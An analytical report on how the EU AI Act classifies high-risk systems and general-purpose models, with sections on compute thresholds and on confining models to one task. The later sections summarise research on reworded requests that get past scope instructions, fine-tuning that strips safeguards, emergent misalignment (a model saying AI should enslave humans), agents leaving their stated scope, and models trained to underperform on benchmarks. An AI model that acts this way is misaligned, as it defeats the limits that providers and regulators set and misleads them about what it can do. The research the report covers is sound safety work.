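Limits are effective only if they are "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". The provider's descriptions still determine the system's class, but the provider can no longer choose which descriptions count.

Capability also affects the assessment, because a more capable assistant makes more of the listed uses feasible, and the same broad advertisement then brings more of them into its intended purpose. A general system is therefore classified partly by what it can do, but only when the provider has failed to limit its uses clearly.

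The Commission's approach has a stronger legal basis in some cases than in others. If a provider's website shows a recruiter shortlisting candidates with its system, but its terms forbid using the system for hiring, the Commission is mostly applying the Act's definition of intended purpose, which already covers promotional material. Treating a provider's silence about a use as intention is harder to justify. The Act describes reasonably foreseeable misuse as use *outside* the intended purpose, while paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what falls inside it. A provider could argue that the Commission has blurred a distinction that lawmakers drew on purpose.

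That argument is weak for a product advertised for "any task in your business", because the company's own advertising covers hiring. It is stronger for a product released with almost no description of its uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the question. In its 2012 ruling on BioSemi's recording device, the Court gave great weight to the manufacturer's intention, though under a different law.

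### Human review and linked components

The European Commission holds that the assistant can still be high-risk when a recruiter makes the final decision. A human reviewer does not change what the system is for, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence for an exemption, for instance if it shows that the system merely tidied an assessment the recruiter had already finished.

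The Commission gives the example of a program that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels each applicant low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but in high-volume hiring the employer may set aside files marked "high risk" before anyone reads them. An assistant that only recommends candidates can therefore be high-risk, just like one that sends the rejections itself.

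Providers might also try to divide the work among several components. One could extract qualifications from the CVs, another could compare them with the job description, and a third could invite the leading candidates to interview. On their own, the extraction and the invitations look like routine office tasks. The Commission would treat all three components as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. Components that would otherwise be exempt lose their exemption when they are part of such a system.

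The same rule applies to agents that carry out linked actions. An agent might open a folder of applications, summarize each one, compare the summaries and fill a recruiter's calendar. The whole sequence can amount to selecting candidates even if no single step looks like selection.

Procedural or preparatory parts of a system fall outside the high-risk class if they are genuinely separable and do not shape the decision. The law firm Freshfields describes this exception as limited. For example, a calendar program that books interviews with people the recruiter has already chosen can stay outside the class. If the program belongs to a system that also chooses whom to invite, it counts as part of that high-risk system.

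Assessing the whole configuration suits general models well because it covers what the connected parts do together. It is less clear who is responsible for the configuration when an employer buys an assistant from one company and an e-mail connector from another, then links them to its own applicant files. Perhaps neither supplier intended the combination to be used for hiring.

### When the customer becomes the provider

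Under Article 25 of the Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission notes that the last case includes general-purpose AI systems. A company can change a system's purpose without changing any code. For example, an employer that adopts an office assistant, properly limited to other uses, as its tool for ranking job applicants could become its provider under the Act.

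The original company then stops being the provider of that specific system. Under the version of Article 25 that the European Union adopted in 2026, the original company must normally help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine companies that do not comply.

But the original company owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion keeps the company's own product out of the high-risk class and leaves a customer who ignores it without the documents needed to comply. Our employer would have to account for the data behind the model and assess the system for ranking people, with access to little more than the chat interface. Few employers could do that, so one that knows the law would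 probably buy recruitment software instead, while one that doesn't may keep ranking applicants without realising that it has become a provider.

It is also unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. A written company policy to rank every applicant with the assistant seems to be one. A recruiter who pastes five CVs into it one afternoon may not have changed its purpose, although the applicants face the same risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

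Until a customer becomes the provider, the intended purpose under the Act depends on the original provider's statements, and an employer's private plans don't change it. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that users of tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT define the intended purpose themselves, because they decide on the specific use, but this applies only after a customer has become the provider. The original provider's statements have to be considered first because Article 25's rule on changed purposes applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If the assistant's advertising has already made it high-risk, the employer remains a deployer and the company that sold the assistant keeps the provider's duties.

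### The same ranking under three kinds of marketing

The employer's 200 applications can now go through the whole classification. Suppose the assistant's provider could have marketed it in any of three ways, with no difference in the software:

| | Broad | Contradictory | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | "For any task in any department" | Shows a recruiter shortlisting candidates | Offers help with letters, meetings and spreadsheets, and rules out judging applicants |
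| Terms of service | Silent on hiring | Forbid hiring | Forbid hiring and all other high-risk uses, as do the manual and sales material |
| Class when sold, under the draft | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Provider for the ranking | The company that sells the assistant | The company that sells the assistant | The employer, if it has changed the intended purpose |
| Technical documentation | The seller must prepare it | The seller must prepare it | The seller may refuse to share it |

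Under all three, ranking is a listed use and involves profiling, so no exemption applies, even if a recruiter checks the list or the task is divided between several components. Applicants also face the same risk of unfair rejection. The marketing determines who must guard against that risk and whether that party has the means to do so.

In the limited version, the provider has to exclude more than hiring, because the assistant could also mark exams, assess loan applicants or help an official examine asylum claims. The provider also has to keep its exclusions up to date, since the Commission can add uses to Annex III. According to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026), a separate Commission report examines whether the list needs updating.

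Complying with the broad version would be much harder still, because intended purpose also determines how authorities judge whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A provider whose assistant is deemed suitable for all the listed uses would have to show that it performs properly in each of them, including recruitment, credit and policing. Most providers would probably restrict the general assistant's uses in writing and sell a separately documented edition for recruitment.

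### Whether the presumption goes too far or not far enough

Companies may object that the draft makes nearly every general assistant high-risk. DLA Piper says paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems and "may set a high bar". Many providers promote their products for recruitment, legal research and public administration, so adding a sentence to their terms would not exempt them. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* says providers of workplace copilots in particular should take note.

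These law firms are probably right about how such products are marketed now. But a company can overcome the presumption by setting clear and consistent limits, so a general assistant is not high-risk merely because it could rank applicants. If a company shows its product choosing candidates, it has little reason to complain when regulators treat that as the product's purpose. The objection is more persuasive for small developers who publish a general tool with a short description and no particular customers in mind.

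Critics on the other side can object that the presumption only rewards careful wording. Paragraph 12 doesn't require providers to block or look for the uses they exclude. Two identical assistants can be classified differently because one company worded its brochures more carefully. By contrast, the Act's new ban on nudification systems takes a provider's technical safeguards into account.

A company that excludes hiring in its terms, instructions and sales material cannot advertise to recruitment departments, let its sales staff demonstrate shortlisting or publish a case study about it. Regulators can check for consistency fairly easily by comparing the terms with the advertisements. Microsoft, for example, could not rely only on the term that forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, because its instructions and sales material would have to be consistent with that term.

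But none of this stops employees from using a well-labelled assistant for hiring. A provider that hosts its assistant could notice if thousands of customers were using it to rank applicants. Under paragraph 12, such evidence would not by itself make a consistently limited product high-risk. The Commission could close much of this gap by requiring a provider that discovers widespread high-risk use either to prevent it or to accept the accompanying duties. This rule would rely on actual use wherever the provider can observe it.

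CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights group, used its consultation response to ask the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose becomes its provider. The group also considers several exclusions from Annex III too generous, including some in educational assessment, welfare administration and migration. The request about deployers addresses the larger problem for general assistants. A longer list of uses would not help the 200 applicants, because their case is already on it, but a clear rule for employers might.

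### Dates and enforcement

The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The Commission had been due to publish them by 2 February and released the draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety law. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's October briefing reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on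 quality management, by October 2026.

Once the rules apply, authorities will be able to re-examine how a provider classified its system, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. Different authorities may supervise the same assistant. The EU's AI Office will generally supervise an assistant if its provider also developed the underlying model, but an employer that becomes a provider by using someone else's assistant for hiring will normally answer to a national authority. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the new dates became law, notes that several member states had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

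Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A purpose-built CV-screening program could remain exempt for years if it doesn't change. Providers of general assistants often replace the underlying models, so their products will lose the exemption much sooner if authorities treat a new model as a significant design change.

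## Where the EU AI Act separates narrow from general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, so they barely cover a company that trains a model and sells it to others to build on. That company may not know how its customers will use the model. A separate chapter covers such companies and classifies their models by how general and how capable they are.

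### How models entered a law about uses

The 2021 proposal graded AI by risk, as "unacceptable", "high" or "limited". According to the European Parliament, Parliament and the member states added the chapter on general-purpose models later. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, says they did so because large models such as those behind ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. The original design made the provider of the finished system the main accountable party. A firm that built recruitment software on someone else's model would have answered for the product even if it didn't know how the model was trained or where it tended to fail.

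The Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for high-risk systems cover different stages of the same supply chain. Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model and licenses it to another that sells recruitment software. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, tell the software company about the model's abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. From December 2027, the software company will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. A company that does both jobs will have both sets of duties.

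The duties for models took effect first, in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the definition leaves open

Article 3(63) of the Act, reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), contains the legal definition. A model is general-purpose if it meets three conditions:

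- It "displays significant generality".
- It can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider places it on the market.
- Other companies can build it into a variety of systems or applications.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns without human labels by predicting missing parts of its data, but only as a typical feature.

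A provider cannot take a model out of the general-purpose class by selling it as a homework helper, but it can keep a system out of the high-risk class by consistently describing other uses in its brochures and terms of use.

The Act does not define "significant generality" or specify how many tasks a model must perform, how well, or how different they must be. Drafting a contract and writing a poem could count as two tasks or as a single task called writing. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, give some guidance. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Recital 99 names large generative models as a typical example.

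### The threshold of 10^23 operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced this vague wording with something companies could calculate. The Commission thought it impossible to list every task a general model must perform, so it chose an indicative criterion. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the elementary calculations a computer performs) and it can generate language, including speech and computer code, or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

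The 10^23 threshold comes from recital 98. The Commission estimated the training computation of eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Its earlier working paper had suggested a threshold of 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^23 in July 2026.

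For most language models the calculation is short:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Making a prediction takes the model roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

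| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2 trillion | 9.6 × 10^22 | Just below 10^23 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Above 10^23, below 10^25 |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just above 10^25 |

Training the smallest of these models on about 4% more text would put it over the first threshold but would hardly change what it can do. The Commission also accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the model's true training compute could be as high as 1.25 × 10^23 floating-point operations.

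A provider may instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The two methods may give quite different answers. One of the Commission's eight reference models has a billion parameters and an estimate of 6.5 × 10^23, based on chip hours. The formula based on parameters and tokens would give that total only if the model had been trained on more than 100 trillion tokens, about three times the most that the Commission lists for any of the others. The choice of method could therefore decide whether a small model counts as general-purpose.

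### Narrow models above the threshold

The Commission lists several models that would fall outside the class even though each took 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold. A chess model and a weather model don't generate language or turn text into pictures, so they fail the second part of the criterion. A speech transcription model passes both parts, because it produces text, but the Commission excludes it if transcription is all it does well. It treats models that read text aloud, sharpen images or compose music from lyrics the same way.

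A model below the threshold is also general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". The calculation therefore settles only the easy cases, and the rest still depend on the undefined phrase in Article 3(63).

The model in the transcription example counts as narrow only if it was trained specifically to transcribe and can do little else. A company that adapted a large language model for transcription would have to consider whether the model still had its other abilities, and the Commission doesn't explain how to test for that.

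### Systemic risk above 10^25 operations

The Act puts some general-purpose models in a further class, those with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once its training takes more than 10^25 operations.

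A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 threshold. Because large training runs are planned in advance, the provider often has to do this before training begins. It may try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk and that the safeguards are part of managing it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking into account its measured capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

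The threshold is fixed, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months, a tenfold increase in 20 months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of models looked likely to pass 10^25 within months.

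In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose reviewing the threshold regularly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the study also recommends raising it to 10^26.

A threshold of 10^26 would again single out the leaders, but it would also drop models that are no less dangerous than before. The legal definition has the same problem. The Commission says that "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of capability, so a provider could argue that its older model has left the class because competitors have overtaken it, even if that model can still help someone make a weapon. A model's rank among current models is a reasonable guide to new risks that nobody has studied, but a poor guide to known ones.

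### When a modified model counts as new

The Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Adapting it to 100 million tokens of legal documents would take about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of one percent of the original compute. If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with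 systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet this threshold. A company whose modification does meet it has to document only the modification, not the whole model. The amount of computation is a weak guide to how much a model has changed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that further training can remove a model's safeguards, and a company could do that with far less than one-third of the computation. Such a change would matter a great deal for systemic risk, which the threshold is partly meant to detect.

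*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another study in the Joint Research Centre's series, discusses measuring the change directly by comparing the two versions' capabilities or individual answers. This would be more accurate but require tests that a small firm might struggle to run. The one-third rule also applies only to models, whereas a change of purpose under Article 25 requires no training.

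### A small model taught by a large one

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train the 8-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 9.6 × 10^22 operations. Generating the text takes about 2.8 × 10^23, because each token requires only the first two of the six operations per parameter. Training the large model took 6.3 × 10^24.

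The Commission doesn't count the computation used to train the large model. It counts computation used to generate unpublished text towards the 10^25 threshold, but for models below that threshold it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. On a plain reading, the small model therefore stays at 9.6 × 10^22, below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, although it learned from a model far above it.

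If the same company made both models, the small one might still count as general-purpose. The Commission regards everything a provider develops from a large training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A different company that trained its own network on the large model's answers would have a better case that its model is not general-purpose. The Commission could still classify the small model as general-purpose because of what it can do, but it describes such cases as exceptional. They will become more common as developers fit more ability into small models. Ansari counts this trend among the main weaknesses of rules based on training.

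### More computation at the time of use

A trained model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. The Act's thresholds cover only computation used before deployment, so they leave out this extra computation. Ansari suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses much more computation per answer.

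A model trained with 10^24 operations would still be general-purpose, so the gap matters mainly at the higher threshold of 10^25. The model would have used only a tenth of that computation despite having the kind of abilities the systemic-risk class was meant to cover. The Commission could designate it, but the provider would have no duty to report it, because under the current rules only training computation triggers notification. The extra computation does make each answer more expensive, but that probably limits casual misuse more than misuse by a well-funded group.

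### A specialised model with many tasks

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model for designing proteins. ESM3 takes partial information about a protein's sequence, shape or function and fills in the rest. It can predict a shape from a sequence, find a sequence for a desired shape, suggest what a protein does and generate new proteins. The Act's term "significant generality" leaves open whether these are distinct tasks or one specialised task.

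The Commission's criterion excludes ESM3 because the model does not generate human language. This troubles Qureshi and colleagues, who judge that the model could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, though they acknowledge that this is subjective. Other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the danger. The Act lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider when designating models with systemic risk, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

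Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train on 771 billion tokens. The standard formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size and that many tokens. Their figure is probably for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, for which the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23.

The difference affects their proposed remedies. One is for the Commission to drop the language requirement. That would cover the largest version, which people can use only through the developer's own filtered service, but the small version that anyone can download would probably still be below the threshold. Another is to test for generality within a specialised field. The most direct is to amend the Act so that a model can be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose, since being unable to write text doesn't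 make a protein model less dangerous. That would need new legislation, whereas the Commission can revise its guidelines on its own.

### How researchers have defined generality

Researchers were defining this class of models before the Commission chose its threshold. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) draws on two of their definitions. Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Gutierrez and colleagues contrast general-purpose systems with fixed-purpose ones, which developers train for a specific task such as recognising voices.

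*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines general-purpose models by their large scale, variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data and use as a foundation for other systems. Under this definition, a general-purpose model doesn't have to be at the frontier, because generality refers to the range of a model's tasks rather than its strength relative to other models.

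In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, written for the Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose testing a model in four areas and combining the results into one measure of generality. The areas are attention; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A conference paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, summarises the approach.

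These definitions would probably classify the hard cases differently:

| Definition | What decides | Small distilled model | ESM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Broad data and adaptability | General | Unclear, as its data are broad only within biology |
| Gutierrez and colleagues | Whether it was trained for a fixed task | General | Unclear, as it has several related tasks |
| *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* | Scale, tasks, training and use as a foundation | Doubtful, because it is small | Not general, because it specialises in one domain |
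| Burden and colleagues | Test results in four areas | General if it scores well | Probably not general |

Testing models directly would best match the wording of Article 3(63), which is about what a model can competently do. It would also work for small distilled models, since their scores do not depend on how they acquired their abilities. But someone would still have to choose a passing score, and that choice could be as arbitrary as the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

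### The case for measuring computation

The main advantage of computation as a measure is that it can be estimated before a model exists to be tested, because a company has to reserve chips and plan its data before a large training run. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that computation is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, regulators can quantify it early in development, and outsiders can verify it. A provider could also manipulate test results by choosing flattering benchmarks or training a model to do badly on them, but it can't train a large model without using the chips.

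Critics answer that the correlation is too loose. According to Ansari's summary, the researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable and not consistently upward, and that capability also depends on how people use a model. CERRE objects to relying on any single quantity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that regulators rely on figures companies report themselves, which makes the claim about verification weaker in practice than in principle.

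Both sides can be largely right because they judge computation for different purposes. It works well for deciding which models to examine before release and badly for deciding how dangerous a model is. Ansari, too, would keep the thresholds as an initial screen. The Act already lets a provider above 10^25 present evidence about capability, but it provides no equally reliable way to identify a capable model below that threshold. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from diverse benchmarks into a simple measure of capability. If the Commission required providers well below 10^25 to report such a measure, it could find distilled models and models that rely on computation at the time of use without waiting for someone else to alert it.

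## Whether a general model can be confined to one task

A company can sell a general model as a homework helper, but that name describes the product accurately only if the model will not, or cannot, do other work. If providers could reliably narrow a general model to one task, a use-based category would again describe what a system can do, as it did for COMPAS. To try this, providers can instruct the model to decline other requests, train it further on one task, remove knowledge from the finished model, leave that knowledge out of the training data, or train a separate small model that never has the other abilities.

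Some of these methods change a model's behavior, and others change its abilities. An assistant that refuses to rank job applicants may still be able to do it, so a user may get the ranking by rewording the request. A weather model can't rank applicants however the request is worded.

### Instructions and topic filters

The easiest way to confine a general model to one task is to state the product's purpose in the instructions the model receives with every request. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested how well agents keep to a stated scope when going outside it would help them reach their goal. Eight models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did 10 percentage points better than its Sonnet 4.6 on the tasks and 35.6 points better at staying within scope. But the most capable models differed widely in how well they stayed within scope, so a provider can't assume a stronger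 model will keep to its limits.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, asked a simpler question: does a chatbot set up for one purpose decline everything else? They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for a human resources department. The instructions gave each assistant's role, what it could and couldn't help with, a standard reply to other requests, and examples. Lei and colleagues then gave these instructions to 20 models with downloadable weights and six that people can use only through the developer's service. Each assistant received three kinds of question:

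- 50 questions within its purpose
- 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, such as mathematics
- the same exam questions after another model had reworded them to look like part of the assistant's job

| Model | Accepted questions within its purpose | Declined plain off-topic questions | Declined disguised off-topic questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
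| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.8 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |

The overall score is 2AR / (A + R), where A is the acceptance rate and R is the average of the two refusal rates. The score is low if either A or R is low, so an assistant that refused everything would score zero.

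On average, the three models at the top of the table failed to decline 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. The 71% that the paper's introduction gives for the disguised questions is actually the difference between the two rates, in percentage points.

Lei and colleagues improved some models by following each request with a sentence that told the model to go back to its instructions. This raised Llama's score from 54 to 95. But with the added sentence, Gemma accepted only 37% of the questions it was supposed to answer, down from 74%. One failure also led to others. After Llama, acting as the human resources assistant, had answered one disguised question, it declined only 3% of the other disguised questions, compared with 69% before.

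The off-topic questions were harmless, so these results don't show that the models would help with anything dangerous. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already declined nearly everything. But Lei and colleagues found a further rewording that got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a programming question outside the assistant's purpose. Even a 95% refusal rate would leave many failures in a popular product, since the assistant would answer about 5,000 of every 100,000 disguised requests.

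The exam questions were easy to classify, because a mathematics problem is clearly not a bank customer's enquiry. Requests close to a product's purpose are harder. A teacher who asks a homework helper which of five personal statements is the most convincing could be marking coursework or choosing a new colleague.

A provider can add a topic filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those outside the product's purpose. The filter works even if the main model ignores its instructions, but it too has to recognise disguised and borderline requests. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues point out in *No More, No Less* (2026) that instructions and filters leave the model's other abilities in its weights, so another prompt may still bring them out.

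In regulated software, even a correct answer can breach the rules if it is outside the product's scope. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for a diagnosis from an assistant that explains the settings of a clinical research platform. The paper recommends testing explicitly for out-of-scope answers. Weissman and colleagues got emergency advice from models under non-device instructions, which is a good reason to run such tests.

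### Fine-tuning on one task

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A company that wants an assistant for its software manuals can fine-tune a model to answer questions about the manuals and refuse everything else. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tried this with three families of models in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the examples of irrelevant requests were diverse. When they were not, circuit breaking did quite well. This method trains the model so that unwanted requests no longer produce the same internal activity as before.

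Fine-tuning a model on examples of refusing off-task requests ingrains refusal more deeply than instructions do, but no set of examples can include every request that customers will make. Fine-tuning on one task also doesn't remove the skills the model already had.

Fine-tuning a model on one task can even change its behaviour on other subjects. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad examples of one task starts giving harmful answers about unrelated things. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues measured this effect in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions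 with good answers.

The control models showed almost no effect, so fine-tuning in itself was not the cause. Models with nearly the same overall rate of harmful answers could also give very different kinds of harmful answers. A provider that checks only an overall score could miss a sharp rise in one kind, such as discriminatory answers.

In the original experiment, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.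 With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests where users asked for the flaws, for example for teaching. Neither dataset produced a similar change. The researchers suggest that the change depends on the intent implied by the examples, not just on the code.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no good way to teach the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere. Both findings could be right. The effect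 may depend on small details of the data and still be hard to avoid when training on data that produces it.

A company that fine-tunes a recruitment assistant on sound examples has little reason to expect hostile answers about other subjects. But if the examples contain unnoticed errors, the assistant may behave badly on subjects unrelated to recruitment. The company would need to test it on a wide range of subjects to find out.

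### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods are meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. One well-known method, RMU, trains the model further until its internal activity on the unwanted subject resembles a random pattern, while its activity on other subjects stays much the same. Afterwards the model does badly in tests on the unwanted subject.

Unlearned knowledge often returns when someone trains the model again. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to models learning to suppress the knowledge instead of losing it. The paper proposes stricter limits on how unlearning may change the network and reports better results than earlier methods.

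Retraining can undo a safeguard even when the new data doesn't involve the forbidden subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to suppress a model's knowledge related to biological threats, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The safeguard quickly stopped working. A customer who adapted such a model to company documents could undo the safeguard unintentionally.

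Retraining requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service, so unlearning is more useful for a product that the provider runs on its own computers than for a model that anyone can download.

Rauba and colleagues propose leaving the knowledge in place and limiting how much of the network each request can use. A language model does much of its work by multiplying by matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Their method replaces a matrix W with the product of two thinner ones, B and A, and uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

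W(g) = B_g A_g

A smaller g narrows the range of calculations the model can perform, and the maximum g restores its full ability. A separate program sets g for each request, perhaps based on the user's role or the risk involved. Rauba and colleagues report that they could suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to others.

This gives the provider more control than a filter does, because the limit applies inside the model and not only to its answers. But the program that sets g has to estimate what each user needs, so a user who disguises a request may still get too much access. The provider can also remove the limit by changing a setting, so an outsider would have to check both the model and how the provider runs it.

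### Filtering the training data

Developers can avoid having to remove knowledge from a model by not teaching it that knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical words and phrases in the training text, and the most effective version of the method replaced them with a placeholder.

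The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse than ordinary models in biology but no worse in subjects further from medicine. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

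The filtered knowledge was also harder to restore. At the largest size, catching up with an ordinary model took 13 times as much medical text for a model trained with the placeholder method as for one that had gone through RMU.

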